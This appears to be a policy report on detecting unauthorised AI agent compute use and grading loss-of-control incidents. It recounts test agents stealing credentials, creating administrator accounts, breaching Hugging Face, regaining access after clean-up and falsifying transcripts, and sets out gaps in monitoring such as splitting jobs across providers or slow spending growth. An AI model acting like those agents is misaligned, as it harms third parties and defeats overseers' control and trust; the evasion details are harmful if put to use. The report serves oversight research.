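To check a customer's statement, the provider needs workload classification, inferring from telemetry what kind of job a customer is running without reading its content. In the procedure Heim and colleagues describe, the provider first lists the hardware arrangements it sells that are large enough to train a leading model, which excludes nearly all of its customers. It then runs or simulates known jobs on that hardware and records the telemetry. It uses these labelled examples to write rules or train a classifier to distinguish the jobs, and tests the result.

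Once the system is in use, the provider verifies each large customer's identity and asks what the customer intends to run. It compares the answer with the classifier's output, and investigates if the two do not match or the classification is uncertain.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips and tells the provider it will use them to answer questions from the public. That work should produce a lot of internet traffic, rising and falling with demand. If the provider instead sees chips working at a nearly constant rate, regular bursts of data between machines and hardly any internet traffic, the customer is probably training a model.

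Heim and colleagues cite encouraging early results, in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs might be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Later in 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed reliable, privacy-preserving classification as an open question.

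In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce to distinguish training from other work. They sampled nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Over about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that were not training. On the hardest unfamiliar jobs, which they had deliberately disguised, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

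These readings pass through software. That is acceptable for a provider monitoring its tenants, because tenants do not control the underlying machine, but a regulator checking a company that owns its data centre would have to worry that the company had altered the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200, and a regulator would need physical access to the hardware to use this method.

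*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a single power meter for a whole facility. Chips that train one model together alternate between computing hard and exchanging results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other loads with a similar rhythm would also trigger it, and the study used no measurements from a real facility.

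At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, 10,000 non-training jobs would produce 306 false flags. If 50 of those jobs ran on clusters large enough to matter, a provider that checked only those 50 would get one or two.

Even a perfect workload classifier would give the same label to an agent that follows its instructions and one that ignores them, because both are running inference. Classification would be more useful for detecting loss of control if an agent began training a model on machines that its operator had rented for something else.

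### Compute thresholds and the arithmetic

Providers can also estimate how much computing a customer has used, which matters because some laws set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

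Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of this speed. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, 1,000 chips would perform about 10^24 operations:

1,000 × 0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24

Ten thousand chips would perform about 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold:

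10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^18) ≈ 2.53 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

| H100 chips | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10^25 (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (four servers) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days |

The provider may not know whether its customer achieved 40% of the chips' rated speed, but it can calculate an upper limit on total computation by assuming that they always ran at full speed. For 1,000 chips over 30 days, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Some developers train with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the rated speed, but even twice that limit is below the EU threshold. The provider can therefore tell from billing records alone that the customer could not have crossed the threshold that month.

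An agent running on a few servers uses too little computing to register on this scale. Four servers with eight chips each could run agents for 25 years before performing 10^25 operations. Even then, they would not cross the EU's threshold, which counts only the computing used to train a model. Some agents need no AI chips of their own because they call a model running in someone else's data centre.

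Legislators chose these thresholds to identify models that deserve more scrutiny, not to catch runaway agents. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the best measure for this purpose because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. Cohere, which develops AI models and has a commercial interest in the matter, objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The objection is still sound for agents, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it has access to.

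### Splitting a job across providers

A threshold also fails if no provider sees the whole job. A June 2025 game-theoretic study by Moon and colleagues at RAND identified this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts the study's example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, that training run could have appeared in providers' records as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Financial regulators call the equivalent practice *structuring*, in which customers split up a large cash transaction because US banks must report those above $10,000.

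Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably detect a developer that splits up a training run to avoid notice. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. They count detection as successful if it forces the developer to spread the work over three years or more, because the leading models will have advanced by then. They did not test this with real providers, and they acknowledge that reporting between providers is only partly in place.

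The small number of providers helps. If there are nine, at least one must host seven or more of the 58 jobs. If that provider can tell that the same customer is behind them, it will see at least 7 × 10^22 operations. But a developer whose job is slightly above a threshold needs just two providers to stay below it. If a job of 1.2 × 10^26 operations were divided equally, each provider would see 6 × 10^25, well below California's threshold, and they would have to compare records to discover the total.

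According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold remain harmless. Training spread across distant sites could undermine the first condition, and more efficient training methods could undermine the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are small by current standards, but the paper warns that frontier training could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. The think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing that don't depend on providers' cooperation.

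### What the law requires of providers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* traces the proposal to a 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers' use of rented machines and a 2023 presidential order on AI. As Rahman and Tajdari note, the 2023 order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

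President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases. The department could still have required identity checks under the older order, but it does not seem to have done so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still treated cloud access as unregulated in May 2026.

Carnegie was analysing the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill that would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. If it became law, the Commerce Department would still have to issue regulations before providers had to verify that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. In June 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article from the security think tank CNAS, called the lack of appropriate oversight a "glaring gap".

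These federal proposals are mainly about foreign access to US technology, so they would do little about an American developer that lost control of its agents on rented American machines. California's legislature came closer to addressing that situation in 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train the most expensive models, and to be able to shut down those customers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, places its safety duties on developers instead.

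The EU also places its duties for large models on the companies that develop them. Compute providers there are subject to more general laws. The NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents, and Heim and colleagues note that operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity must report their energy performance. A regulator could learn from the energy reports that a facility used a lot of electricity, but not what its customers were running.

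India has gone further on identity. In April 2022, its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, directed cloud and data-centre companies to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership, and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years. The directive resembles Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, but it has no compute threshold and is meant for general cybersecurity.

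### Privacy and competition

Customers rent machines on the understanding that the provider will not inspect what they run, and AI developers have particularly valuable secrets to protect. Egan and Heim expected a significant industry backlash against any scheme that seriously weakened privacy, so they proposed using information the provider already has, such as chip-hours and cluster type. Seferis and Fist add that providers could identify customers in reports by code instead of legal name. These proposals address the privacy concern well for billing records, but less convincingly for detailed telemetry. Heim and colleagues concede that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data.

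Checks also cost money. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the US spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. If only US providers had to run the checks, some customers might switch to providers in other countries. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* warns that overly broad restrictions could make US providers less competitive and deprive the government of intelligence and leverage. It recommends using identity checks to restrict specific entities of concern. Carnegie lists similar benefits of leaving access open, including insight into what Chinese technology companies are doing.

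Compute providers would need to compare records to find a job split across several of them, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on this.

Heim and colleagues expect the overall effect on competition to be small, because their proposals cover only the largest providers and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This limit also makes the loss of privacy easier to accept. But an agent that rents a few servers is a small customer, and so is the haulage firm whose agent started a second server overnight. To cover them, a provider would have to check almost all its customers, which would make the objections about competition and privacy much stronger.

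## Spotting an agent that uses compute without permission

A provider that cannot investigate every small customer can still notice when activity on an account changes abruptly. Cloud companies, AI developers and firms that sell access to models do this through anomaly detection. They record what normally happens on an account or machine, and raise an alert when activity departs from that pattern. Banks use the same method to monitor cards. A bank doesn't know why a customer is buying things, but a first purchase abroad followed by five more within the hour is a good reason to call her.

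What developers, compute providers and safety institutes can notice depends on whose compute the agent is using. The agent may be doing unapproved work on its developer's machines, using a cloud account that it has paid for or entered with exposed credentials, or sending requests to a model through another company's paid interface.

### On the developer's own machines

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect internal agents "egregiously misusing compute" by the time agents automate most of the developers' research. For example, an agent might train an unapproved model or use a lot of inference to look for ways around oversight. The suggested measures include monitoring, compute limits on experiments, and a plan for restricting an agent's access and shutting it down. These measures should also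 withstand an agent's attempts to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

The simplest baseline is a list of approved jobs. A data centre's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, can record who started each job and what it may use, and staff can compare that list with what the chips are doing. This works much better than watching total use, because a job without an approved owner stands out however small it is. If a developer has 10,000 chips, an unapproved job running on eight of them all day would use 192 of the 240,000 available chip-hours, or 0.08%, which nobody would spot in the daily total.

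The comparison fails if the agent does its unapproved work inside an approved job, as the July agents did. OpenAI had authorised the hacking tests, so the tests' chip use would have looked normal. The 19 July alert came instead from unusual activity by the package server's accounts. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations to watch for machine identities behaving "like a very fast, very tireless human".

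Machine accounts are good candidates for a baseline because most do very little. A package server normally has no reason to create administrator accounts, so an alert on its first attempt would seldom be false. According to OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pods (groups of containers running on the company's machines), all of which its models had created.

The developer also has the most direct power to suspend a job, because it owns the job and the machines. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to go from the first alert to stopping the test runs. OpenAI has since changed its default, so the teams it pages should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. The company is also building tools to halt every test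 of a given type at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

Stopping everything is hard, even for a company that knows what it is looking for and is searching its own machines. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down one last version, which had been getting little traffic.

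### On a cloud account

Cloud companies already search for hijacked accounts, partly because thieves use them to mine cryptocurrency at the account holder's expense. Mining is fairly easy to recognise. Thieves earn more when they use more computing, so they tend to rent as many powerful machines as the account allows, often in a region where the customer has never run anything. The machines then work near full capacity day and night and keep contacting a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work. Providers can compare those connections with lists of known pools without reading the customer's files.

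An agent that only needs somewhere to run commands or store files can use one cheap machine, so it may not use enough compute to stand out. The provider then has to rely on less obvious signs, such as a log-in from a new location, a credential used again after months of inactivity, or copies of one deployment under unrelated accounts.

OpenAI's agents left this last kind of trail in May. Hugging Face hosts small web applications as well as models and datasets, and agents in a research run had found six exposed credentials belonging to its users. At 20:49 on 26 May they put up an application that relayed web traffic, and nineteen minutes later they put up another under a second account. The platform could have seen this pattern across the two accounts, though neither account holder could. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode with the July break-in, and it doesn't say in its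 report whether Hugging Face noticed the May activity.

To build a baseline, a provider chooses what to measure, collects a few weeks of readings, and decides how large a departure should trigger an alert. The choice of measurement can matter more than the alert threshold. Suppose the haulage firm with the stray server normally spends $400 a day on computing, and its provider sends an alert when a day's bill is more than 20% above the average for the previous 30 days. The extra server adds $60 a day, or 15%, so no alert goes out. If the firm had never run more than one server for its delivery records, a provider that also counted servers could have sent an alert as soon as the second one started.

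A moving baseline can also hide a slow change. If an agent increased the firm's spending by 1% a day, each day's bill would never be more than about 16% above the previous 30-day average. Spending would double in 70 days without setting off the alert. A fixed ceiling that only a person can raise would catch this, though having to raise it whenever the business grows would be a nuisance.

When an agent opens and pays for a new account, the provider has no earlier usage to compare its activity with. The provider can only compare the account with those of other new customers and rely on identity and payment checks, which are weakest for small accounts.

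After an alert, the provider can message the customer, freeze the credential, block outgoing traffic or suspend the account. The stronger measures can disrupt legitimate work if the alert is wrong. For example, a single log-in from a hotel could lead the provider to shut down a clinic's booking system. Asking the customer first is sensible if somebody has stolen the account, but less useful if the customer's own agent is responsible and nobody who could answer is awake.

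### What a provider could see in July

During the July break-in, agents used a container rented from Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, as an outside base. A Modal customer had put up a service that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The service carried the name of CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, but Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later clarified that an unknown third party had deployed it.

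OpenAI's timeline shows what happened in the container. The right-hand column lists the traces these events would normally leave, though Modal may not have collected all of them.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | The agents first run code in the container | One more stranger using a service built for strangers |
| 9 July, 11:34 | They run commands with full privileges | Process records from inside the container |
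| 9 July, 20:16 | They open an interactive session | A connection that stays open unusually long |
| 12 July, 09:50 | They launch a scan of Hugging Face's stored data | Heavy traffic to one outside company |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The container joins Hugging Face's private network | New network software and an encrypted tunnel |

The volume of activity would have been a poor guide. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 reconstructed actions for 11 July, the busiest day. Even if all of them had passed through the container, that would be about five a minute, which is unremarkable for a public service that runs code. The clearest sign, a connection to another company's private network, came more than three and a half days after the agents first ran code in the container. By then they had been inside Hugging Face's production systems for almost two days.

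The interactive session was a weaker sign but much more useful, because it began about 32 hours before the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. If Modal had suspended the container that evening, the agents would have lost their base, although they could still have reached the internet through OpenAI's package server and might have found another base.

Modal has not said publicly what it saw at the time. Its *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that its platform and isolation held and that no other customer's workload was affected, but doesn't mention an alert. The company points out that customers have to choose to expose a sandbox without authentication, and advises them to restrict the sandbox's outgoing traffic. This is a fair defence of the product, since Modal had rented out a container for running untrusted code and it worked as designed.

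The best public evidence from inside the container came from the victim, Hugging Face. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while fighting off the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct events. It was lucky that the logs were still there, because providers often destroy short-lived sandboxes and the files inside them after use. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, concluded from the incident that durable security telemetry is needed. In practice this means copying a sandbox's records somewhere that neither the agent nor the routine clean-up can reach.

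A second company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, stores software packages for its users. On 9 July the agents found one user's credentials in a public archive and, 45 minutes later, uploaded their first files to that user's account. They kept storing files there until 13 July. The company could have watched for uploads from an unfamiliar address, or searched public archives for its users' credentials and cancelled any it found.

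Organization 1's access records may also have linked the two victims. OpenAI's package server fetched files from the account, and Hugging Face found the same account in its own investigation. Someone who knew to check the records could therefore have connected OpenAI with the attack before 20 July. OpenAI's report describes no alert from Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence of harm there beyond the use of the one account.

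According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in total but did not name the services. The company did not describe any of the other activity as comparable in severity or scale to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Through a paid model interface

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet, often called inference providers, can usually learn more about a customer's agent than a compute provider can. Each request arrives with a key that identifies an account, and the provider may be able to read the request itself. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers switch off the logging of requests and answers. Even then, the provider needs to count tokens for billing, and it can see when each request arrived and from which internet address.

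A provider's baseline for each API key might include tokens per hour, the models used, and the usual IP addresses. Suspicious changes include a key being used from two countries at once, or dozens of new accounts sending nearly identical system prompts, which could mean that copies of one agent are running them. Round-the-clock activity is weak evidence, because many legitimate agents also run continuously.

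Higher spending is a good signal of an unauthorized agent only on small accounts. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day, costing about $75. Over a month, that comes to about $2,250. A hobbyist who normally spends $20 a month would see their bill rise more than a hundredfold. A company that spends $50,000 a month would see its bill rise by only 4.5%, and might attribute the increase to a busy month.

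Resale makes unauthorized use even harder to detect. A software vendor may build an agent into its product and serve hundreds of clients through a single account with the inference provider. If the vendor has 300 clients of equal size and one client's agent triples its use, the vendor's total rises by 0.7%. The vendor can trace the increase to that client, but the inference provider probably can't.

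An inference provider can respond in smaller steps than a company that rents out machines. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list blocking particular users, limiting how often they can call the model, removing features, forbidding some uses, and withdrawing the model. In one of their scenarios, a company learns that agents running on its model are stealing trade secrets. It brings back an hourly limit on requests for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. Such a limit suits an uncertain alert because it only slows service for legitimate customers while the company investigates. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write the right to take such steps into their contracts in advance.

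Reading the content of requests also causes false alarms, because a victim studying an attack sends much the same text as the attacker. After the July break-in, Hugging Face did its forensic analysis on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). IMDA describes this as a way to examine raw attack logs without an outside provider's safeguards blocking the work.

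### Is inference traffic the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to the large inference providers "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available". Even if an agent changes its behaviour, accounts and tools, one that depends on one of the most capable models has to send every step of its reasoning to wherever that model runs, and only a few cloud companies run such models. They also cite industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing by 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

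An inference provider can learn far more from an agent's traffic than an outside observer can. Requests to a model are normally encrypted, so someone watching the network can see which provider a machine contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent, but not what the requests contain. An agent that sends its requests through a relay hides the provider as well. The study's summary suggests that people without privileged access could monitor this traffic, but elsewhere the study compares the work to signals intelligence and acknowledges that outsiders can see almost nothing of a company's agents in a well-run cloud.

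Even the provider would have difficulty distinguishing an unauthorized agent from the many legitimate ones. If the provider serves a trillion tokens a day, the very active agent in the study's estimate accounts for one token in 200,000. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is an unreliable signal and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. Because unauthorized agents are rare, most of these alerts would be false alarms, as with a developer's own monitors.

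Agents that run on open-weight models do not need a large inference provider, and the study finds that a fully local agent leaves almost no trace for outsiders. A cybersecurity director interviewed for the study said that a system as capable as the leading models needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, which is one or two ordinary AI servers. Smaller models need less. The study cites a count of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models modified to remove safety training, with 43.1 million downloads in total. If an agent rents servers to run such a model, the compute provider could still notice the account, but there is no compute provider if the model runs on hardware that somebody owns.

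This kind of monitoring would have missed the July agents for a different reason. OpenAI was running the models itself, and only the agents' commands and the results crossed the internet, so anyone at Modal or Hugging Face watching for connections to outside inference providers would have found none. Anthropic's tests and the UK AISI's did not involve escaped agents buying model access either. The method suits agents that run on outside machines and depend on commercial models, unlike those in the main cases of 2026.

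The argument supports control better than it supports detection. If an agent depends on a commercial model, the company selling access can stop the agent's reasoning by cancelling one key, wherever the agent's other machines are. However, the company can do this only if someone tells it which key the agent is using.

### When the provider has a stake in the developer

Some compute providers also develop models or invest in the developers they supply. Google develops models and runs a cloud business. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic.

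A company that both develops AI and provides the compute knows what its jobs are for, but its security staff may have to suspend a colleague's project. A provider that has invested in a developer would have to interrupt the work of one of its largest customers. Both therefore have little reason to look for unauthorized use. An independent provider has less to gain from the developer's success, though it may be just as reluctant to lose the account. Contracts could help by stating what evidence permits a suspension and who decides, so that nobody has to settle this while the job is running.

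However, independence wouldn't enable a provider to know whether an act was authorised. On 19 July, agents using valid credentials set up new public entry points in OpenAI's own cloud account, which may have exposed part of its research system to the internet. To the cloud company, this was a customer opening a service to the public, which is routine. The company could have settled the matter by calling OpenAI, but it would have needed a reason to call.

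Modal would have had more trouble knowing whom to call. Its obvious contact was its customer, but the agents belonged to OpenAI. Information about the incident spread slowly even after OpenAI had connected it with Hugging Face. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) noted that neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's account had named Modal. Modal's name became public on 28 July, when its chief technology officer confirmed its customer's part in the incident to Reuters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). That was 19 days after the agents first ran code in the container. On 29 July, Fortune reported that OpenAI had promised to notify the owners of the affected services directly. Modal did not state in its note when it found out.

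There is no agreed channel for such warnings. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended secure lines of communication between developers, regulators and standards bodies. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues were still asking for data-sharing arrangements between infrastructure providers and independent monitors. A basic channel would need someone on call at all hours at each developer who could say whether traffic from a given address at a given time came from one of the developer's own runs. A safety institute could keep the list of contacts and pass on questions from providers that did not want to reveal a customer's name. Providers would not have to share anything their customers had written.

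If Modal had phoned OpenAI on such a line on 10 July, the person on call might have said, honestly but wrongly, that the agents were not OpenAI's, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board. But the call would have given OpenAI an address and a time to search for in its logs, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

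## Shared criteria for warning signs and severity

If Modal had phoned OpenAI on 10 July to describe odd traffic, someone there would have had to decide how serious it was. The staff on call on 27 June had an accurate description of what the agents were doing and let the run continue. A shared criterion makes such decisions depend less on one person's judgement. It defines a behaviour, a way to observe it, a threshold, and a level of seriousness that determines how fast people must respond.

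Two companies worried that agents may be acquiring resources without permission could turn that worry into a shared criterion by agreeing to act whenever an agent creates an administrator account on a machine that its task record does not list. One such account in the machine's own account log would be enough evidence. Whoever saw it would pause the run within 30 minutes and, if the machine belonged to someone else, also call its owner. Given the same log and task record, both companies would reach the same conclusion, but both would miss an agent that used an existing account.

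Having different organisations grade the same events would be a simple way to test whether they apply a criterion alike. Suppose two of them grade 100 events and each calls 10 serious, but only five of those are the same. Their overall agreement is high, at 90 events out of 100, but they agree on only five of the 15 events that at least one of them called serious.

### Seven indicators and six levels

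The most detailed proposal comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. It adapts a method that intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to get early warning of missile launches and troop deployments. An *indicator* is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it is happening. IST based its seven indicators on interviews, two crisis simulations and four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. It did not report a grading trial like the one above.

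| Indicator | Behaviour | Signs that IST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent chains of thought; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight; working with other AI systems to gain access | None listed separately |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs through misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use; misleading answers across different kinds of user |
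| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | None listed separately |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond the authorised limits | Unusual software requests, network connections or permission requests; attempts to copy data out |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Worse results in new settings; meeting a target by harmful or unintended means |
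| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Unlogged changes to the model; unexpected changes in its parameters |

Unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest to a usable criterion, because ordinary security tools can record most of its signs. But IST does not specify how many unusual connections should trigger an alert, or over what period.

IST's warning levels resemble the colour-coded scales that governments use for terrorism threats:

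- *Level 0:* nobody has observed any indications, even in research.
- *Level 1:* indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
- *Level 2:* isolated incidents occur in production, meaning real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- *Level 3:* several production incidents show a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur in the same system or context, or behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated.
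- *Level 4:* production incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred. Systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms also belong here.
- *Level 5:* control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and there is harm on a large scale. A system that successfully pursues misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects on other systems, also belongs here.

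IST joins many of these conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case has to meet one of them or several. It is also unclear whether the levels describe an overall situation or a single incident. IST modelled them on both terrorism threat levels, which describe the situation of a whole country, and the US government's cyber severity scale, which grades individual incidents. Level 4 mixes the two by using both "widespread", which can only describe many incidents, and "in a single case".

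### Grading by what people would have to shut down

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades incidents by the response they would justify. He adopts the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, he sees no point in a response plan and recommends hardening infrastructure in advance. The extremely costly cases fall into three classes:

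- *Class 0* justifies only local measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
- *Class 1* justifies significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions or cutting parts of the network.
- *Class 2* justifies a widespread emergency shutdown that could include the power supply.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which humans lose control because systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents. These trip automatically and reset easily, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. For adversarial incidents, he recommends that people escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

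He warns that if they relax the measures too early, they will be back where they started. OpenAI's experience fits this warning quite well, since agents were back on the internet within three days of the 5 July clean-up.

Gruetzemacher's paper does not cover detection. He acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that telling an accident from an adversary is very important during detection, but he does not explain how to do it. His classes are therefore useful only once somebody has worked out what is happening. IST has the opposite gap because its levels come without a list of actions, which it promised in February to cover in later publications.

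### What public bodies have written or adopted

No national safety institute appears to have adopted IST's levels or Gruetzemacher's classes. Both remain proposals.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more official connections, since its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. But they took part as individuals, and the text is, in its own words, "not a policy document". Its priorities include research to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for behaviour that undermines control, so such lines evidently did not exist in July 2026.

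The Singapore Consensus is more specific about how to assess loss-of-control risk. It says researchers should measure capabilities such as evading oversight, persuading people, seizing money or computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks, and then ask how often and why models use them. Recent experiments on shutdown resistance and self-replication make this assessment more concrete, but the Singapore Consensus treats them as evidence about component abilities. It still considers assessing the risk much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

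Its most useful recommendation for shared criteria may be that evaluation reports should record the system version, the environment, the task, how testers drew out the model's abilities, what counted as success, and what assumptions connect the behaviour to a risk. Without these details, two laboratories cannot tell whether they have seen the same behaviour.

The International AI Safety Report provides the definition that Gruetzemacher adopted and a way to organise the evidence by capability, propensity and deployment environment. According to the Singapore Consensus, 29 national governments back the report. Because it is a review of evidence, backing it does not commit them to act on any of its findings.

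In October 2026, NIST, which houses the US safety institute, and two security agencies published voluntary US guidance on control incidents, the nearest thing to a criterion written by national bodies. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the agencies wrote it mainly for people who train and evaluate advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action beyond an agent's limits, and its distinction between control incidents and near-misses gives a rough idea of severity. But two companies could easily disagree about what is "significant".

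In Britain, AISI supported the creation of the Loss of Control Observatory, which has its own rule for counting incidents. Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026) reports that the Observatory searches users' posts on X and counts cases of a model showing signs of intentional deception, manipulation or evasion of safety rules. It had counted more than 1,600 cases in 2026 by August. The rule is broad enough to track trends in reports, but a single post is not enough evidence to justify shutting down a server.

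### Grading the July incident

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026, puts the Hugging Face break-in at level 2, along with Anthropic's and AISI's cases. The institute argued that the incidents had moved from test environments to production and that all showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

It is hard to reach the same answer using IST's own table. For the Hugging Face incident, IST named two indicators, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. It named the second because OpenAI had described the model as "hyperfocused" on its test. Two indicators in one system meet a condition for level 3. In the AISI case, IST found three indicators (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three in a single case meet a condition for level 4.

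IST did not explain why neither condition raised the grade. The short summary of the levels at the front of the February report omits the two-indicator condition, which may explain the first discrepancy, but the three-indicator condition appears in both the summary and the full description. A grader could still reject level 4 by also requiring incidents to be widespread, but then the number of indicators in a single case would hardly matter.

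Evidence published later in August would raise the Hugging Face grade. Profile.ru reported that about 700 agents had worked together on the attack, and IST's definition of manipulation includes working with other AI systems to gain access. METR found that agents had falsified passages in their transcripts, which looks like deception. With four indicators, the case meets the three-indicator condition.

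A strict grader could instead choose level 1, because the agents were in a controlled evaluation and no customer was using them. IST treats the incident as a production one because the agents reached real systems. That is sensible, but IST doesn't specify in its definition whether "production" refers to the agent or to its victim. Graders can therefore place the same break-in anywhere from level 1 to level 4.

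On Gruetzemacher's scale, the July incident probably does not count as loss of control. OpenAI could stop the runs itself, so the case fits what he calls "sub-LOC", in which oversight has weakened but people have a straightforward way to regain full control. Yet one of his examples of a Class 0 incident, published two months before the break-in, closely resembles it. In that example, a rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware that exploits previously unknown software flaws, people detect and terminate it, and later evaluations either stop or move to a more secure environment.

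Class 0 includes events that developers are "trivially able to arrest", but his definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly. The paper does not reconcile the two.

It is also hard to say whether the incident was accidental or adversarial. The agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which Gruetzemacher lists under accidents, but they also worked around OpenAI's restrictions, as an adversary would. A circuit breaker that reset itself after a quick check would have been the wrong choice, because the agents regained access soon after the July clean-up.

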